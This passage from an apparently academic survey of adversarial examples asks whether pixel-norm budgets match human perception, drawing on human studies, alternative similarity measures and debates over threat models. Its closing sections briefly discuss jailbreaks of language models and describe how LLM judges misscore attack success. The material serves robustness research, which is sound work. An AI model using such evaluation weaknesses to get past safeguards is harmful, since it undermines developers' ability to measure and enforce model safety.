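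| Images and size of the change | Unaltered | Made to fool the network | Made to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4% to 5% of pixels (L0) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 norm of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ norm of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

For the L0 test, a team member edited 75 digits by hand in a photo editor while checking the network's predictions. For the other two tests, the attack program favoured changes that lowered SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that matches human judgements better than pixel norms do.

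The L0 result is the strongest evidence against assuming that people cannot see a change with a small norm, because published attacks did change that many pixels. The L2 and L∞ limits were generous. Carlini and Wagner needed an average L2 norm of only 0.33 on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and the L∞ limit of 0.1 is more than three times the usual one. Sharif and his co-authors also stress that they tested what a limit permits, and that an attack within the limit may still produce changes people overlook.

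Bartoldson and colleagues tested how well people classify images perturbed at the usual budget of 8/255. Their best CIFAR-10 network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the team labelled the attacked versions of these images and then the originals. On average, they labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly, 25% below their result on the originals.

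The team counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. That left 727 invalid images. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had produced a clear picture of the wrong class. In the others, people could no longer make out the right object.

The team estimates from these results that people would correctly label 90.46% of all 10,000 attacked images. This is an upper estimate because it assumes they would make no mistakes on the 7,371 images the network got right. It is also based on three people who knew the subject well. They also mislabelled more than a tenth of the originals, so some of the 727 images may have been hard to recognise before the attack.

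The network's robustness probably contributed to the result. Bartoldson and his co-authors cite a 2023 experiment by Gaziv's team, in which people were easier to mislead with images made against a robust network. An ordinary network changes its answer after a change that means nothing to people, whereas a robust one may change its answer only when the image starts to resemble the other class. If so, the norm would become a worse substitute for human judgement as defences improve.

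### Glimpses and forced choices

Other experiments test whether perturbations computed for networks also affect people. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed images to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds each, followed by flashes of random patterns that interrupt further visual processing. The viewers then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. To make the perturbations transfer to people, the team computed them on ten networks at once and blurred the networks' input as the eye blurs the edges of its field of view. The L∞ limit was 32 of 255 brightness levels, and a perturbation of this size is visible.

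A visible perturbation could cause mistakes just by spoiling the image. As a control, the team turned each perturbation upside down before adding it, which kept its size and texture but meant it no longer matched the image. Each viewer was tested on up to three pairs of classes. In 61 of the 91 combinations of viewer and pair, viewers did worse with the matched perturbation than with the flipped one. In another test, neither of the available answers was right. For example, a viewer might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. For all three pairs, viewers chose the attack's target class significantly more than half the time.

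*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), by many of the same researchers, gives an effect size for what is probably the same experiment. The matched perturbation raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval) compared with the flipped control. In the later team's untimed test with cats and dogs, the error rate was 13.5% with the matched perturbation and 8.9% with the control, although Elsayed and his co-authors had concluded that the images did not fool people who had unlimited time. The 2023 team allows that the perturbation may have hidden important parts of the picture.

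They therefore designed three experiments with smaller changes and no time limit, each with almost 400 people. The limit on the changes ranged from 2 to 16 brightness levels. Participants saw two altered versions of one picture and chose the one that looked more like a given class, such as a cat. In one experiment, the attack had pushed the two versions towards different wrong classes, so participants might have to decide which of two altered pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat.

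In all three experiments, people chose the attack's target class more often than chance, by 3 to 7 percentage points. The effect grew with the perturbation limit but was present even at a limit of 2 levels. In the experiment with two wrong classes, people chose the target class 52% of the time at that limit, while a network not used to make the images did so 85.3% of the time.

This experiment controls well for guessing, because people chose differently between the same two pictures when the question changed. Earlier findings of this kind had been questioned. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can anticipate the labels that machines give to a wide range of adversarial images, including ones that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that this agreement dropped to near chance under stricter controls on the choice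 of images and answers.

Veerabadran and colleagues show that a change of 2 levels can affect people. But their participants made few errors when labelling single images, even at 16 levels. In those images the perturbation biased a forced choice but left the ordinary label intact, and an intact label is all that the definition of an adversarial example requires of human perception.

### Spotting the perturbation

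People may also notice that someone has altered an image even if they can still name the object. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), a paper on attacks against models that process images and text, includes two tests of this. In the first, participants looked for perturbations in 50 images, half of them attacked. They flagged 42% of the attacked images at a limit of 16 and 27.4% at a limit of 8. They also misjudged more of the clean images at the lower limit, so some of their correct answers were probably guesses.

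The second test compared four attacks, all with an L∞ limit of 16. Ten people each saw 40 attacked images and had to pick the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. The experimenters had told them that exactly half were altered, so the percentages only rank the attacks. Still, the ranking shows that perturbations with the same limit can differ greatly in visibility.

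*IAP* (2025) describes an attack that alters only a patch of the image. When 28 people with a background in machine learning compared attacked images with clean ones, they identified 4.2% of IAP's images and 94.5% of those from another patch attack. IAP chooses the patch's location and contents to make it less visible, so attackers can evidently make changes much harder to see by optimising for something other than a norm.

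### When the right answer changes and the network's does not

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, turn the usual attack around. They look for a perturbation within the budget that changes the label people give while the network's label stays the same. If f(x) is the network's label and h(x) is the one people would give, then

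f(x + δ) = f(x), h(x + δ) ≠ h(x), ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

They call the result an invariance-based adversarial example, because the network ignores a change that matters.

Their program takes an MNIST digit and searches the dataset for the closest image of another class, allowing small shifts and rotations. For the L0 version, it then groups the differing pixels into clusters and copies over only some of the clusters. In one case, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5. A member of the team also altered 50 randomly chosen digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and the team counted a change as successful if at least 70% of them chose the same new digit.

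| Limit | Success of the program | Success by hand |
|---|---|---|
| L0, about 26 pixels on average | 55% | not reported |
| L∞, ε = 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| L∞, ε = 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

On the images at ε = 0.3 that had changed people's answer, an undefended network agreed with the new answer 33% of the time, while Mądry and colleagues' network, trained at the same limit, never agreed with it. The team also trained a series of networks at different limits, and those trained at higher limits agreed with people less often.

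Even a proof of robustness does not prevent this problem. One of the networks was proven to label at least 87% of test images correctly under every L∞ perturbation up to 0.4. On the program's 100 images at that limit, the network's label matched the original 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proof is mathematically correct, but it is based on the assumption that the original label remains right under every permitted perturbation.

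At ε = 0.3 or 0.4, a robust accuracy of 100% would be a defect, because the test counts any change from the original label as an error, even when people would change their answer too. The handmade sample is small, but at ε = 0.4 at least 88% of its images can be perturbed enough to change people's answer, so a classifier that always agreed with people would have a robust accuracy of at most 12% on them. At 0.3, the usual MNIST limit, the maximum is 74%. The best public attack on Mądry and colleagues' network leaves it at 88%, which is only possible if the network disagrees with people on some images.

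The problem is milder for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. When Bartoldson and his co-authors removed the 727 invalid images, their network's robust accuracy rose from 73.71% to 79.49%. The remaining 1,902 errors were on images that passed their validity test, so invalid images explain only a minority of the network's errors.

Choosing a better budget cannot remove the conflict. In the example of the 1 and the 7, the classifier can still mislabel the shifted 1 if the L2 budget is below 4. A budget of 6.4 covers the shift, but then the classifier must also label the 7 as a 1. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance without this flaw would be as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. Such a distance would place every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another. Anyone who had it and one labelled example of each class could classify a new image by copying the label of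 the nearest example.

Networks can learn this excessive invariance because MNIST digits are centred and straightened, so the training set contains few of the borderline images that would expose the mistake. Adding small rotations and shifts during training brought the networks' answers closer to people's, but networks trained with large budgets still agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.

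*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies a related case, image changes that should make people answer wrongly before the model does. It describes an experiment that would compare people's accuracy on these images with their accuracy on images with ordinary noise of the same L2 norm, but so far it has only proxies for the human answers.

### Other measures and what they cost

Pixel norms are popular partly because of habit. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used pixel norms, half of them because other papers did. Norms are also easier to optimise with than any alternative, because PGD can project onto the limit with a simple formula.

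Perceptual distances are designed to approximate human judgements of similarity. One of them, SSIM, is differentiable, so an attacker can add it to the objective as a penalty. But like a norm, it can rate images that look alike as different and images that look different as alike. Sharif and his co-authors found an SSIM of only 0.36, where 1 is a perfect match, between a photograph of a horse and a slightly transformed copy. Two portraits with different faces scored 0.95, higher than the 0.87 between one of the portraits and a noisy copy of it.

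A newer measure, LPIPS, compares how a neural network responds to the two images:

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

where φ(x) lists the network's normalised internal activations. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses this distance in place of the norm and permits every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε. Each evaluation of the distance now requires a pass through a network, and its gradient requires another pass back. The permitted set has no simple shape, so the attacker has no formula for projecting onto it and must use a penalty or an inner search. The measure can also be wrong in ways an optimiser will find. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) examines imperceptible perturbations that reverse a metric's verdict on which of two images is closer to a third.

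The Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, is the least work needed to rearrange the brightness of one image into that of the other, where work is the amount of brightness moved times the distance it moves. If we scale each image to a total brightness of 1 and measure along rows and columns, moving the stroke of the 1 gives a distance of 1, and adding the bar gives about 3. The Wasserstein distance therefore ranks the two changes correctly, which the pixel norms do not. But computing it is itself an optimisation problem. A full plan for moving brightness between two MNIST images has 784², or 614,656, entries, and an exact attack has to stay within the distance limit at every step.

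Spatial transformations move pixels instead of changing their values. A rotation combined with a shift has only three parameters, so an attacker can try 31 angles with 25 shifts each, or 775 images, without computing a gradient. This search covers only rotations and shifts. A more flexible attack gives every pixel its own displacement, but it needs interpolation between pixels to obtain a gradient and a penalty to keep neighbouring pixels together.

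Combining measures helps only to a limited extent. Allowing an attack to use either a small rotation or a small L∞ perturbation covers more of the changes that people overlook, but still permits every misleading L∞ perturbation. Requiring two measures to be small at once excludes some misleading images, but it also excludes more of the harmless ones.

*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* tested all the pixel norms, earth mover's distance, SSIM and a neural network's representation, and found that none of them predicted well which small changes people would notice. Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) published human ratings of adversarial images in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* so that others could develop better measures. They also used the ratings to evaluate fifteen existing measures.

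The most direct solution is to ask people. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) uses human judgements of similarity to guide the search. The search converges after a few rounds, but it is hard to repeat for 10,000 images. Testing the limit once, in advance, takes less work. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025), a brain-imaging study, used a pilot experiment to confirm that people could not detect noise at the chosen limit.

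### Similarity in text

Text has no equivalent of making a pixel slightly brighter. The simplest measure of a change to text counts the words or characters that differ, and it fails in the same two ways as a pixel norm. Changing "good" to "bad" reverses a film review with one word, while replacing ten words with synonyms may leave the review's meaning intact.

An attacker can instead choose from a list of permitted substitutions, as Dalvi and colleagues' spammer did with synonyms, or limit the distance between a language model's numerical representations of the original and altered texts. The first method requires a discrete search, and a 20-word sentence with ten synonyms for each word has about 7 × 10²⁰ versions. The second method has a gradient, but a gradient step rarely ends at an actual word, and the language model's errors affect the measured distance.

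Similarity has no purpose in jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a language model produce content its developer has forbidden. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that an image attack is interesting only if the image still shows the original object, since replacing a cat with a dog proves nothing. In a jailbreak, the harmful output is unwanted whatever the input was, so the attacker has no original to stay close to.

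### Do real attackers face a norm limit?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that most defence papers study toy games unrelated to any specific security problem. They classify attackers by what they may submit. At one extreme, the attacker receives an image and must return one that people cannot distinguish from the original. Other attackers only have to preserve the content, avoid suspicion or include some payload, and some face no restriction.

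Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to evade software that recognises the broadcast. The pirate can crop the picture or film a television screen, and the viewers won't mind as long as they can follow the fight. A defence against changes of 8/255 would not stop this. Gilmer and colleagues ask researchers who claim a security benefit to name at least one realistic case in which the attacker faces the limit they study. They exempt some of the work on spam, where a limit on the number of changed words has a practical justification.

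The argument is strong against claims of security, but people also study robustness for other reasons. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) lists measuring progress towards human abilities as one of them, because a network that outperforms people on ordinary images can do worse than any person on perturbed ones. This purpose requires no real attacker, but it does depend on people still giving the perturbed images their original labels, so the evidence from human experiments matters more here than the boxing match example.

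Rando and colleagues defend the norm-bounded problem as a necessary but not sufficient test. They argue that a classifier that fails on tiny perturbations is not robust, and that a fixed limit lets researchers compare methods numerically. They add that the field still hasn't solved even this toy problem. Tramèr and Carlini co-wrote both this paper and the one on invariance. The two positions are compatible if the budget is so small that no permitted change alters the true label, because only then is robustness within the budget necessary. A budget of 0.4 on MNIST clearly fails this condition, and 8/255 appears to fail it for some CIFAR-10 images.

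Research on language models shows that without such a limit, it is harder to tell whether an attack has succeeded. With images, anyone can check whether a pixel has changed by more than 8/255 and whether the label is wrong. With jailbreaks, researchers often ask another language model to judge the answer, and Rando and his co-authors describe several ways this goes wrong. Many judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if it is harmless. A defence that filters output with a similar model can score almost perfectly because it makes the same mistakes as the judge. Companies also update their models without notice, so a second team may not be able to repeat the test on the same system.
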